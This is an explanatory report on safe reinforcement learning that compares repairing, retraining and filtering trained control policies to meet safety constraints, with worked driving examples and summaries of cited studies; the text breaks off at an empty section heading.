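# Making a trained policy obey safety constraints: repair, retraining and the cost in reward

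## Trained policies, safety constraints and three ways to respond to a violation

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The program receives a numerical reward for its actions, and the training procedure adjusts it to collect more. The result is a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action and is usually a neural network. Engineers use this method to train controllers for robots and vehicles, and developers of language models use it in the later stages of training. A policy can earn a high reward and still do things its owners cannot accept. They often discover this only after training, when the policy mostly works. They can then change the policy slightly, retrain it with the safety requirement included, or leave it unchanged and correct its actions while it runs.

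The example is a car whose policy was trained in simulation, on dry roads. The car holds its lane, brakes smoothly and arrives on time, but on ice it slides out of its lane.

### States, actions and return

The usual mathematical model for such a problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (for the car, its position, its speed and nearby traffic), a set of actions (steering, braking, accelerating), a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything about the past that matters.

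A policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s_0$ produces a trajectory $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ of states and actions. Its return is the total reward along the way,

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes late rewards count for less than early ones (with $\gamma = 1$ it is a plain sum). Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over starting states and over whatever chance events the road supplies.

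No outcome is forbidden in this model. If leaving the lane subtracts ten points and a fast trip adds twenty, accepting an occasional slide out of the lane in exchange for a fast trip increases the total reward.

### What a constraint can demand

A safety constraint rules some policies out, whatever their return. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, go through seven common ways of writing one. The most popular is the expected-cost constraint. It attaches a cost $c$ to each step, say 1 for every step outside the lane and 0 otherwise, and limits the average total over an episode of $H$ steps:

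$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le \xi.$$

Here $\xi$ is the budget and $\gamma_c$ is a discount factor for costs. This formulation is appealing largely because cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so constrained optimisation methods can handle both together.

A chance constraint limits how often anything goes wrong at all:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t \le H\big] \le \xi.$$

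A hard constraint permits no violation on any trajectory:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[s_t \notin S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for all } t\big] = 1.$$

Oh et al. (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, adopt the hard form of the constraint for systems in which even one failure is unacceptable. They note that this is the limiting case of a cost budget, with the budget set to zero.

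Unlike a hard constraint, a small budget for expected cost can still permit serious crashes. Suppose the budget is 0.1 steps outside the lane per trip, with no discounting. One car stays in its lane on 999 trips out of 1,000, but on the remaining trip it skids on ice, hits a tree and spends 50 steps off the road. Its expected cost is 50/1,000 = 0.05, half the budget. A second car never leaves the road but touches the lane marking for a single step on one trip in ten, so its expected cost is 0.1, just within the budget. By this measure, the car that hits the tree is safer. A 1% chance constraint also favors the first car, which passes while the second fails, because it depends only on whether a violation happens and not on how bad it is. Under the hard constraint, both fail. Assigning a higher cost to a crash than to a touched line would help, but with any finite cost and any positive budget,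 some rate of crashes is still allowed.

An example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows the same spread in an optimal policy. At each step the policy either goes left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or goes right, which ends the episode. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy always goes left five times and then stops. If only the expected damage must stay within a limit $c$, the best policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ at each step. For $c = 5$ the average damage is again 5, but the probability of 5/6 at each step implies that about one episode in six has no damage and about one in 38 has 20 units or more.

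Some of the constraints imply others. An episode with a violation contains at least one unsafe step, so the probability of a violation can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. An owner who wants a violation on at most 1% of trips can therefore limit the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.01 per trip, which is a more tractable constraint. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this approach and states that the implication does not hold in reverse. A car that fails on one trip in 200, for 50 steps each time, meets the 1% limit, but its expected count is 0.25, so the stricter constraint excludes it. Excluding such policies may reduce the return.

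The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds "with high probability", meaning that in all but a small share of training runs, every policy selected for execution keeps its *expected* cost within budget, though single trips may still exceed it.

### Safe now and already lost

An engineer can usually list the unsafe states, such as being off the road or in contact with a pedestrian, but a policy must also avoid states that are not yet violations but lead to one under any sequence of actions. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call these states irrecoverable. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 100 metres ahead that it cannot steer round. On a dry road, braking at 8 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop. On ice, braking at 1 m/s², it needs 200 metres, so it will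 hit the obstacle whatever the policy does.

*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines two sets of states. The feasible set of a policy, $X^\pi$, contains the states from which that policy stays safe forever. The largest feasible set, $X^*$, contains the states from which at least one policy could do so, and it always includes $X^\pi$. No policy can stay safe from a state outside $X^*$. If a state is inside $X^*$ but outside $X^\pi$, the current policy will fail from there but another would not. The success of any response to a violation depends on how many of these states it can make safe.

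(The names vary a good deal. Oh and colleagues write of the maximal controlled-invariant safe set, and *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) of the maximum endlessly feasible region.)

*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) gives an example of the in-between region. In a simulation built from real driving logs, a car approaches a red light while another vehicle enters from the side. At nine seconds, a network's estimate of the policy's future safety falls below the alarm threshold. Under the original policy, the car crashes at 14.1 seconds. When a modified policy intervenes briefly from the nine-second mark, the car speeds up slightly and avoids the collision, with the other traffic replaying its recorded movements. At nine seconds, then, the car was heading for a crash under its own policy, but the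 crash could still be prevented.

On a finite set of states there is a simple way to find which ones are lost. Mark every failure state with $V = 1$ and all others with $V = 0$, then repeat the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow \min_{a}\ \max_{s'} V(s'),$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states that action $a$ might lead to. The minimum is there because the policy picks the action, the maximum because any possible outcome counts against it. With each pass the mark spreads backwards, from the crash to the states that cannot avoid it. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, use this recursion to define a fault: an action that can take the system from a state that some policy could keep safe into one that no policy can. For the car on ice the fault is whatever left it doing 20 metres per second at the 100-metre mark, when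 anything above about 14 was already too fast. The skid comes later.

That delay makes policies hard to fix. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, object to methods that only block actions whose next state is unsafe, because the action that caused the violation may have come many steps earlier. They also note that the lost region can't be computed exactly in general, since the problem is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. Thomas and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that an irrecoverable state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps. This is reasonable for a car, where looking ahead as far as the stopping time is enough.

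### How a violation comes to light

A counterexample is a starting state from which the policy reaches an unsafe state. Testing searches for counterexamples by running the policy on sampled cases. Guan and Li ran an existing driving policy through 1,708 simulated scenarios, many chosen for being unusual or hazardous, and it collided or left the drivable area in 244. Random sampling often misses rare failures. If one trip in 1,000 ends in a crash, a test of 1,000 random trips has a 37% chance of finding none. Fuzz testing tries to improve those odds by generating many varied and deliberately awkward inputs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes methods including one that uses a statistical model to steer the search towards likely crashes and another that learns what normal inputs look like and then generates departures from them.

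Testing checks a policy only on the cases tried, while a verifier covers a whole set of states at once. The verifier used by Kresse and colleagues starts with a box of states and computes an outer bound on every state the system could reach in one control step. It then repeats the calculation from that bound. If the bound never includes an unsafe state, the policy is safe for the number of steps computed, and if the reachable set also stops growing, the policy is safe indefinitely. The bound can include states the system never reaches, so a failed proof does not show that the policy is unsafe.

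Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, use the word "verifier" only for a procedure that always terminates and returns a genuine counterexample for every unsafe policy. If such a procedure finds no counterexample, the policy is proven safe. With a weaker tool, an owner may repair a policy that was already safe.

Violations surface after training for three reasons, each corresponding to a different part of the model. First, a new requirement can enlarge the set of unsafe states. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) starts from such a case, a walking-aid policy that was trained for a stable, low-effort gait and may not yet meet any safety constraint. Second, a change in the environment can alter the transition function, as ice does for a car whose sensors do not detect it.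 In both cases $X^*$ itself may shrink, and then no policy can stay safe from some starting states that used to be fine. Third, the policy may have had an untested flaw from the start, typically in states that training never covered.

Guan and Li focus mainly on a milder problem, the single disturbance. For example, another driver runs a red light and forces the car out of its feasible set, but the set itself doesn't change. If the policy can get the car back into the set, it can drive as well as before, whereas it may drive much less well after a lasting change in the road surface.

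### Repair, retraining and run-time correction

The three responses differ in what they alter and in what the owner must have to hand.

| | What changes | Policy's weights | Original training data | Reward function | Model of the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | The existing policy, as little as safety allows | Needed | Some methods | Some methods | Usually, to find or check safe actions |
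| Retraining | Potentially every action | Only to start from a checkpoint | Only when learning from stored data | Needed | A simulator, real experience or stored data |
| Run-time correction | Only the actions that would be unsafe | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, or a safe set computed from one |

Repair modifies an existing policy so that it meets the safety property and otherwise stays close to what it was. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, assume that the owner can read and adjust the weights but no longer has the training data. They let a separate safety controller override the policy whenever it is heading towards a violation, record the substitute actions, and train the policy on them until overrides become rare. They also require minimal deviation, meaning that the repaired policy should differ from the original as little as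 possible. This difference can be measured in more than one way. The walking-aid work repairs one layer of a network by constrained optimisation, and finds that the smallest change in the weights does not guarantee the old performance. It therefore minimises the loss on the original training data instead, which means the owner must still have that data.

Retraining optimises the policy again with the constraint included, from scratch or from an earlier checkpoint. It needs the reward function and a supply of experience, and the new policy may not resemble the old one. But the optimiser can search for the best safe policy, however different it is from the old one. Even the best safe policy may earn less reward than the unsafe one did, and the difference is the reward given up to satisfy the constraint.

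Run-time correction leaves the weights alone and adds a safety filter, a component that inspects each proposed action and replaces the unsafe ones. The filter that Zhou and colleagues describe first simulates the policy several steps ahead. If the simulation ends badly, the filter checks whether any sequence of later actions could still keep the system safe after the proposed one. If none could, it searches for a substitute action, and if there is no substitute, a violation is inevitable according to the model. The ideal filter, as Oh and colleagues define it, passes an action unchanged if the system is certain to remain in the largest feasible set, and replaces it otherwise. A filter built from a finite model of the system is usually called a shield. All these filters depend on the model being right. One that assumes dry-road braking will let the car reach the 100-metre mark at 20 metres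 per second even if the road is wet.

These categories overlap at the edges. Guan and Li freeze the original network and attach a second one that adds corrections only when a gate opens. Their method is meant as a repair but operates much like a filter.

Fine-tuning, in which further training adjusts all the weights of the existing policy, is harder to classify. *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (2023) treats "retraining and fine-tuning based on counter-examples" as a single approach, and Guan and Li describe safety fine-tuning as "empirical retraining". Boetius and Leue present repair as the way to avoid costly retraining, yet their repair algorithm uses gradient-based optimisation to update the policy's parameters, which for a neural network could mean all of them. When a paper claims that retraining damages a policy, or that repair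 preserves it, readers therefore cannot tell from the label alone which procedure it means. The training objective is a better guide. An update to every weight counts as repair if the objective keeps the new policy close to the old one, and as retraining if the objective covers only reward and the constraint.

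## The case for repairing the existing policy

People who favour repair argue that much of the policy already works. The driving policy that Guan and Li tested, for example, was safe in 1,464 of its 1,708 scenarios. The owner of such a policy wants to fix the 244 known failures without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

The owner often also lacks what a new training run would need. Zhou and colleagues work without the cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) or the training data. Some policies never had a reward function. Zhou and colleagues' driving policy learned by copying a person who drove a simulated car, and the robots in Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024), *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, also learned from human demonstrations. To retrain such a policy by reinforcement learning, the owner would first have to write a reward function,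 and a badly chosen one can teach the wrong behaviour. Majd and colleagues also object to using reinforcement learning for machines that people wear, because it learns through mistakes, and a prosthetic leg would make those mistakes while someone was walking on it.

Retraining can also break behaviour that already worked, because it can change the action in any state. Kresse and colleagues avoid retraining for this reason, and in Guan and Li's comparison, reinforcement learning on the failed scenarios made 593 of the 1,464 previously safe scenarios unsafe. *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (2026) is motivated by the same risk, that correcting one failure can disrupt a nearby success. *SafeAdapt* (2026) considers how to train a policy for a new task while proving in advance that it stays safe on the old one.

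Finally, a small repair preserves evidence from earlier tests. If an owner has tested a policy for a year, the results still apply to every trip that avoids the altered states. After a full retraining, the owner has to test everything again. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to proofs, keeping the old safety proof for the unchanged part of the state space and constructing a new one only around the change.

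All of these arguments depend on the repair being small, so it matters how one measures the size of a repair.

### How far a policy has moved

The simplest measure of a repair's size is the number of states in which the action changes. It suits a policy that is a finite table, and the owner can review the changes one by one. But finding the smallest repair by this measure is hard. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) considers games in which a player tries to reach a goal whatever an opponent does. It proves that deciding whether a losing strategy can be turned into a winning one by changing its action in at most $k$ states is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in every case. Practical tools therefore look for a small repair, not necessarily the smallest.

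Zhou and colleagues instead define deviation as the expected disagreement over the states that the policy visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi'}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\pi'(s)\neq\pi(s)\}\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the original policy, $\pi'$ is the repaired one, and $d_{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that the repaired policy visits. Expected disagreement can reverse the ranking given by a simple count of changed states. Suppose one repair changes 500 states in which the car spends a total of 0.1% of its time, while another changes a single state in which it spends 5%. The second repair changes far fewer states, but its expected disagreement is 50 times larger.

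Weighting by visits leaves out any changes a repair makes in regions the repaired policy avoids. Those changes matter as soon as a gust of wind or another driver pushes the car into such a region. Both measures also ignore the size of a change, so a one-degree steering correction counts as much as turning the wheel to full lock.

KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, does take size into account when the policy is random. In a given state it is

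$$D(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a \pi'(a)\log\frac{\pi'(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the policies agree, and infinite if the repaired policy can take an action that the original never takes. If the order of the two policies were reversed, it would be infinite whenever the repair ruled out an action that the original sometimes took, as a hard constraint requires.

For continuous actions such as steering angles, Zhou and colleagues place Gaussian noise around the original policy's action. Minimising the divergence then reduces to minimising the squared difference between the old and new actions along each trajectory. Their algorithm uses this squared difference, although their formal definition counts disagreements, and the two measures can rank the same repairs differently. Ten changes of 0.1 have a total squared difference of 0.1, against 1 for a single change of size 1, so the ten small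 changes are better by squared difference but worse by the number of disagreements.

### The closest safe policy for a single decision

For one decision, the closest safe policy in KL divergence has an exact formula. Suppose that in some state the original policy chooses an unsafe action with probability $p$, where "unsafe" includes any action that makes a later violation unavoidable. Let $\bar\pi$ be the original policy conditioned on safe actions. It gives unsafe actions probability zero and scales up the rest in proportion, so that $\bar\pi(a)=\pi(a)/(1-p)$ for every safe action. Any safe policy $\pi'$ puts all its probability on safe actions, and for those $\pi(a)=(1-p)\,\bar\pi(a)$. Substituting this into the definition gives

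$$D(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)=D(\pi'\,\|\,\bar\pi)-\log(1-p).$$

The last term is the same for every safe policy. The term before it is never negative, and is zero only when $\pi'=\bar\pi$. The closest safe policy is therefore the conditioned original, $\bar\pi$, and its divergence from the original policy is $-\log(1-p)$.

The loss in reward is just as easy to bound. Let $m_s$ be the original policy's average reward when it acts safely and $m_u$ its average when it acts unsafely. The original earns $(1-p)m_s+p\,m_u$ and the repaired policy earns $m_s$, so the repair loses

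$$p\,(m_u-m_s)\le Rp,$$

where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward.

At $p=0.01$ this is a strong argument for repair, because the divergence is about 0.01 and the loss is at most 1% of the reward range. In states where the original policy is already safe, $p$ is zero and the formula leaves the policy unchanged.

At $p=0.5$ the divergence is 0.69 and the loss can reach half the range. Suppose a car takes a fast, unsafe route 50% of the time, a slow, safe route 49% of the time and a safe detour 1% of the time, and the routes are worth 10, 1 and 9 points respectively. On average it earns 5.58 points. Conditioning preserves the relative probabilities of the safe actions even when they favor a poor one, so the conditioned policy takes the slow route 98% of the time and earns 1.16 on average. The loss of 4.42 is within the bound of $Rp = 4.5$, but a policy that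 always took the detour would be just as safe and earn 9.

At $p=1$ the original policy gives safe actions no probability, so there is nothing to condition on. Every safe policy is infinitely far from the original, and the divergence can't be used to choose the closest. This case is common because many controllers are deterministic, and a deterministic policy has $p=0$ or $p=1$ in every state. The Gaussian noise that Zhou and colleagues add avoids the problem by giving every action some probability. But it also replaces the original policy's preferences among actions with the assumption that the best substitute for an unsafe action is the numerically nearest safe one.

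The reward bound also applies to only one decision. If $p$ is 0.01 at each of 100 steps, the divergences add up to about 1, and each changed action can lead to states the original policy would never have reached.

### Copying a safety controller, then undoing the damage

The main algorithm of Zhou and colleagues deals with whole trajectories. It starts from the safety controller's overrides, which the policy learns to imitate until they become rare. As printed, the formula for this goal minimises the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 when the controller leaves the policy's action alone, so it selects the policy that the controller overrides most often. The equals sign inside the indicator should be a "not equal" sign.

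The basic method, naive repair, works in rounds. After each round, the policy trains on the actions recorded in all rounds so far. These include the policy's own actions where the controller accepted them, so the policy trains on some of its old behaviour as well as the corrections. The procedure stops after a round in which the controller never overrides the policy, which gives confidence that the policy is safe but doesn't prove it.

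The weakness of naive repair is that the controller searches for any sequence of actions that avoids a violation, whether or not it is fast or comfortable. A policy that copies the controller perfectly will also copy its bad driving. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound on the lost performance, and this bound can grow with the square of the trajectory's length when interventions are frequent.

Their second algorithm tries to recover the original behaviour without losing safety:

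1. Run naive repair to obtain a safe policy and a set of safe trajectories.
2. Adjust the states and actions in those trajectories slightly, so that the actions move closer to what the original policy would have done. The adjusted trajectories must still follow the model of the system, which the algorithm approximates as linear near each trajectory, and must stay safe.
3. Update the policy to follow the adjusted trajectories.
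4. Run naive repair again in case the update has made the policy unsafe, and return to step 2 until the deviation stops shrinking.

The optimisation in step 2 always has a solution, because the trajectories are already safe and can be left unchanged. If naive repair fails in a later round, the algorithm returns the last safe policy.

Zhou and colleagues first tested this on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley in as few steps as possible. The original policy took 83.8 steps on average, but it broke a rule they added that the car must not exceed a set speed at the top. The naively repaired policy needed 89.3 steps. The minimal-deviation policy needed 84.9, avoiding four-fifths of the slowdown, and obeyed the rule in every run without intervention.

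Their other test closely resembles this report's example of a car on ice. A policy drives a simulated car round a roundabout at a target speed of 8 m/s, and a frictionless patch of road makes the car slide out of its lane. The car must return to its lane within five seconds of leaving it. The controller has only an approximate model of the car.

| | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) | Steps to finish |
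|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no ice | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 | 396 |
| Original policy, ice | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
| Original with safety controller, ice | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| Naive repair, ice | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Minimal-deviation repair, ice | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

The safety controller got the car back into its lane but slowed it almost to a halt, and the naively repaired policy learned to do much the same. With the minimal-deviation policy, the car never slowed below 5.2 m/s and stayed closer to the lane centre than it did with the controller.

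Zhou and colleagues then removed the ice and ran both repaired policies on the original road. The naively repaired car steered inward where the ice had been, briefly crossed the inner lane boundary and came back. The minimal-deviation car stayed in the middle of the lane. They suggest that the naive policy may have overfitted to the icy runs. The policy's inputs are the car's position, speed and heading, but not friction, so it has to use the same steering at that spot whether the road is icy or dry. The car may still have met the five-second requirement, but naive repair had worsened its driving on a stretch the original policy handled without trouble, which repair is supposed to avoid.

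The experiment covers one roundabout, one patch of ice and an otherwise empty road. It is good evidence that a repair should stay close to the original policy, but it includes no retrained policy, so it does not show that repair beats retraining.

### Repair without a controller to copy

An owner without a safety controller needs another way to find out which actions are safe. Boetius and Leue propose a procedure that finds counterexamples to the policy's safety, changes the policy to remove them, and searches again. It keeps every counterexample it has found so that a later change can't bring back an earlier failure unnoticed.

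The difficult step is removing the counterexamples. Boetius and Leue measure the safety of a starting state by the worst moment on the trajectory that follows:

$$V^\pi(s_0)=\min_{t}\ c(s_t),$$

where $c(s)$ is zero or positive exactly when state $s$ is safe. For the car, $c$ could be the distance to the edge of the lane, counted as negative outside it. A trip that comes within 0.3 metres of the edge scores 0.3, and a trip that slides two metres out scores −2. The repair then looks for the policy with the highest expected return for which $V^\pi$ is not negative at any known counterexample.

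Checking this condition directly means simulating a whole trajectory for every candidate policy. Gradient-based optimisation is also difficult, because the policy's output feeds back into its input at every step and the gradients can grow out of control. Boetius and Leue therefore train a second network, a safety critic, to predict $V^\pi$, and use its prediction in place of the simulation. They can train the critic on the trajectories that exposed the original problem.

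If the critic wrongly predicts that a counterexample is safe, the constraint already appears to hold there, and the optimiser won't change the policy to fix it. Each round therefore starts by retraining the critic until it gives a negative score to every counterexample that is still unsafe, and only then updates the policy.

Even this can loop. Once the policy has changed, the original counterexamples may no longer be unsafe, so the critic's training no longer has to account for them. The next policy update could then return to the original weights, which the critic no longer rates as unsafe, and the cycle would repeat. Boetius and Leue avoid this by keeping the old unsafe trajectories in the critic's training constraints.

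They report no experiments and leave the evaluation to future work. Their objective also fits the argument for repair rather badly. It maximises return subject to safety, with no term that keeps the new policy close to the old one, and it requires the reward function. An owner who chose repair to protect existing behaviour would get only whatever protection comes from starting at the old weights.

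The method of Majd and colleagues, called SARP, does penalise distance from the old policy. It needs a predictive model, a network that takes the current state and action and estimates something relevant to safety, such as whether a collision will follow or how much pressure a foot will bear. The model doesn't have to predict the whole next state. The repair minimises

$$\|\pi_\theta-\pi_{\text{old}}\|^2-\sum_c\lambda_c g_c+\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_c g_c^2,$$

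where $g_c$ measures the predicted violation of constraint $c$ and is zero when the constraint holds. The multipliers $\lambda_c$ start at zero and become more negative for as long as violations persist. The weight $\mu$ grows each round, so any remaining violation becomes steadily more expensive. The procedure stops when every state in the demonstration data satisfies the constraints. The robot doesn't have to move during any of this, because the optimisation uses only stored data and the predictive model.

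The main test uses a simulated robot that drives between rooms in a hospital. Majd and colleagues trained the original policy on half an hour of joystick demonstrations and the collision model on three hours of random wandering. Over 200 test trips, the original policy reached its goal 68.7% of the time, and 74.4% of the recorded moments were safe, meaning no obstacle was within 0.3 metres. After repair, these figures were 98.1% and 97.8%.

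They compared this with two established methods of safe reinforcement learning, both starting from the same original policy. The retrained policies reached the goal on 72% to 78% of trips after three hours of training, and on 90% to 97% after 18 to 30 hours. So the repaired policy completed more trips with far less robot time. But the retrained policies were safer. After the longer training, 0.1% to 0.6% of their recorded moments were unsafe, against 2.2% for the repaired policy. None of these policies would satisfy a hard constraint, but an owner who could tolerate a few violations might well prefer the retrained ones.

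The test is also an odd one to cite in favor of repair, because the original policy failed on almost a third of its trips. It shows that this kind of repair can improve a weak policy, but it provides less evidence about whether the repair would preserve a good one.

Repair depends heavily on the accuracy of the predictive model. In a test by Majd and colleagues, less accurate collision models reduced performance more than safety. The share of safe moments stayed above 94%, but the robot reached its goal on fewer than 90% of trips once the model's accuracy fell below 96%.

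Majd and colleagues also repaired a controller for a powered prosthetic ankle, with a limit on the pressure under the heel. In walking tests with one person, the pressure stayed within the limit. On stored data, the repair fixed at least 99% of the unsafe samples, but it also increased the error in predicted ankle angle on samples that had been safe, by 2% when the controller could read the pressure sensors and by 30% when it could not. They suggest that the repaired policy adjusts the ankle some time before the unsafe moment, which would change actions that were safe in themselves.

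### Limiting the change in advance

SARP and naive repair both update a shared network, so correcting the action in one state can change the action in another. Two methods from 2026 avoid this by determining where the policy may change before changing it.

Kresse and colleagues work with controllers that divide the state space into cells and take a single action in each. Their repair method, ReachECO, starts when a verifier finds a cell from which the system might reach an unsafe state. It looks for a different action in that cell after which the system can continue safely. If there is none, the mistake came earlier, so the method moves back one step and searches again, now requiring safety for one more step. For the car on ice, it would keep moving back until it reached a point where braking still worked. Repairing different failures can require different actions in the same cell, so a solver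 then looks for one assignment of actions that meets every requirement and stays close to the original controller. The resulting patch adds a correction only in the chosen cells.

Kresse and colleagues applied the method to five controllers for a car that follows another vehicle. They gave it the set of states from which a collision is unavoidable, and it repaired all five by changing an average of 8.2% of cells. With information only about the collisions, it still repaired all five but changed 12.6% of cells. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 after repair, so the original controllers had been losing reward as well as crashing.

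Whether the patch changes the controller less than fine-tuning does depends on how the change is measured. Two baselines trained a controller further on the failures that a verifier had found, mixed with safe examples from the original controller to limit side effects. They changed the action in 97% and 48% of cases, far more than the patch did. But for the baseline at 48%, the average size of the change was 0.036, the same as for the patch, because its changes were more frequent but smaller. That baseline also used a different type of network, which was safer to begin with, so the comparison is imperfect. An owner who wants to review each change would prefer the patch, but the two are about equal for one who cares about the average change in steering or braking.

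In harder problems, the repairs changed a much smaller share of the cells. For the docking controller with the most unsafe behaviour, the repair changed 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of one percent of the total. In a third test, a controller for a small car had shown no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier could not certify it until 39 cells were changed. The flaw may have been real but rare, or it may have been a false alarm caused by the verifier's cautious estimates. Either way, the owner gets a certified controller, and the change will hardly ever affect how it behaves.

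Lv and colleagues consider a policy that has a safety proof and then meets a new obstacle. The proof is a barrier certificate, a function that is zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. Once the function is zero or negative, it can't become positive as the system moves, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. A new obstacle adds unsafe states where the function may still be negative, so the proof no longer holds.

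The repair draws a box around the obstacle and changes the policy and the certificate only inside it. It first keeps the policy fixed and tries to refit the last layer of the certificate network. If that fails, it adjusts the policy and the last layer together. If that fails too, it retrains both networks from the start, only for states in the box. A final check covers the states where the system enters or leaves the box. When Lv and colleagues shrank the box to 0.6 times its default size in two of their test systems, neither refitting nor adjustment worked, presumably because the policy had too little room to steer round the obstacle.

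In tests on four small control problems, with five new obstacles in each, the method restored the safety proof every time. After all five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% below that of the original policy. Some loss is unavoidable because the original policy never had to go around any obstacles. Retraining the policy and certificate for the whole state space worked for the first obstacle in three of the problems but exceeded its two-hour limit from the second obstacle on. In the fourth problem, it never finished.

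Repair still required some retraining, though. In Mountain Car and in a pendulum problem, refitting the certificate and adjusting the policy both failed to handle the first obstacle, and the method succeeded only by training a new policy inside the box.

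## The case for retraining with the constraint included

People who favour retraining would train a new policy for the whole state space, not just inside a box around one obstacle. The old policy solved a problem with no safety constraint, and the best policy with the constraint may be quite different. A rule that keeps the policy close to its old behaviour can therefore preserve actions that were right only without the constraint.

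Suppose a car can reach its destination in 10 minutes by a hill road or 14 by a main road, and its trained policy always takes the hill road. In winter the hill road is icy, and the car skids unless it slows to a crawl, which makes the trip 25 minutes. A repair method that starts from the skid will find the nearest change that prevents it, which is to slow down on the hill. ReachECO, the method of Kresse and colleagues, moves back from a failure only until it finds a safe action, so it would never change the turn at the junction, and the trip would take 25 minutes. A policy trained with the constraint could learn to take the main road and arrive in 14, so only four of the 15 minutes that the repair adds are needed to satisfy the constraint.

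Repeated repairs can also undo each other. If one patch steers left around ice and a later patch steers right to avoid oncoming traffic, the second may bring back the failure that the first one fixed. Boetius and Leue guard against this by keeping every old counterexample, and Kresse and colleagues by solving for all known failures together. But a method that has to satisfy all the requirements at once already does much of what retraining does. Even patches that don't conflict can add up to a poor policy, because each one makes a small change to the previous policy and nothing directs the series towards the best policy overall. This may explain some of the reward that Lv and colleagues' policies lost over five obstacles, though there is no fully retrained policy to compare them with.

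The best direct evidence for retraining so far comes from a paper by Majd and colleagues that argues for repair. In their hospital test, the policies retrained the longest were safer than the repaired policy but reached the goal slightly less often. The test therefore supports the claim that retraining can produce a safer policy, but not that it finds a better way to do the task.

### The Lagrangian and one round of training

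The usual framework for retraining is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds one or more expected-cost constraints to the ordinary model. With a single constraint, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le \xi,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return, $J_C(\pi)$ the expected total cost and $\xi$ the budget. Most training algorithms can only maximise a single number, so the standard approach combines the two in a Lagrangian:

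$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-\xi\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily cost counts against reward, and can be read as a price for the constraint. An engineer could choose it by hand, but it is hard to know in advance which value will bring the cost within budget. A primal-dual method adjusts it automatically. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its return and its cost.
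2. Change the policy's weights to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
3. Replace $\lambda$ with $\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-\xi)$, or with zero if that is negative, where $\eta$ is a step size.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, test a standard version of this method, PPO-Lag, with a budget of 25, a step size of 0.035 and a starting multiplier of 0.001. Suppose the policy's average cost is 35, which is 10 over the budget. The multiplier rises by $0.035\times 10=0.35$, to 0.351. A manoeuvre that adds 4 points of reward and 10 units of cost is worthwhile, because its penalty is 3.51. If the average cost in the next round is 30, the multiplier rises by 0.175, to 0.526. The manoeuvre's penalty is now 5.26, more than the reward it adds, so training makes it less likely.

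In the second round the multiplier went up even though the cost had fallen. It keeps rising until the cost is back within budget, so the penalty is highest just as the policy meets the constraint. Training then pushes the cost lower than necessary, the multiplier falls, and the policy may start to violate the constraint again. Belouadah and colleagues describe this delay in the multiplier as a well-known cause of oscillation in primal-dual training.

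### What a zero duality gap guarantees

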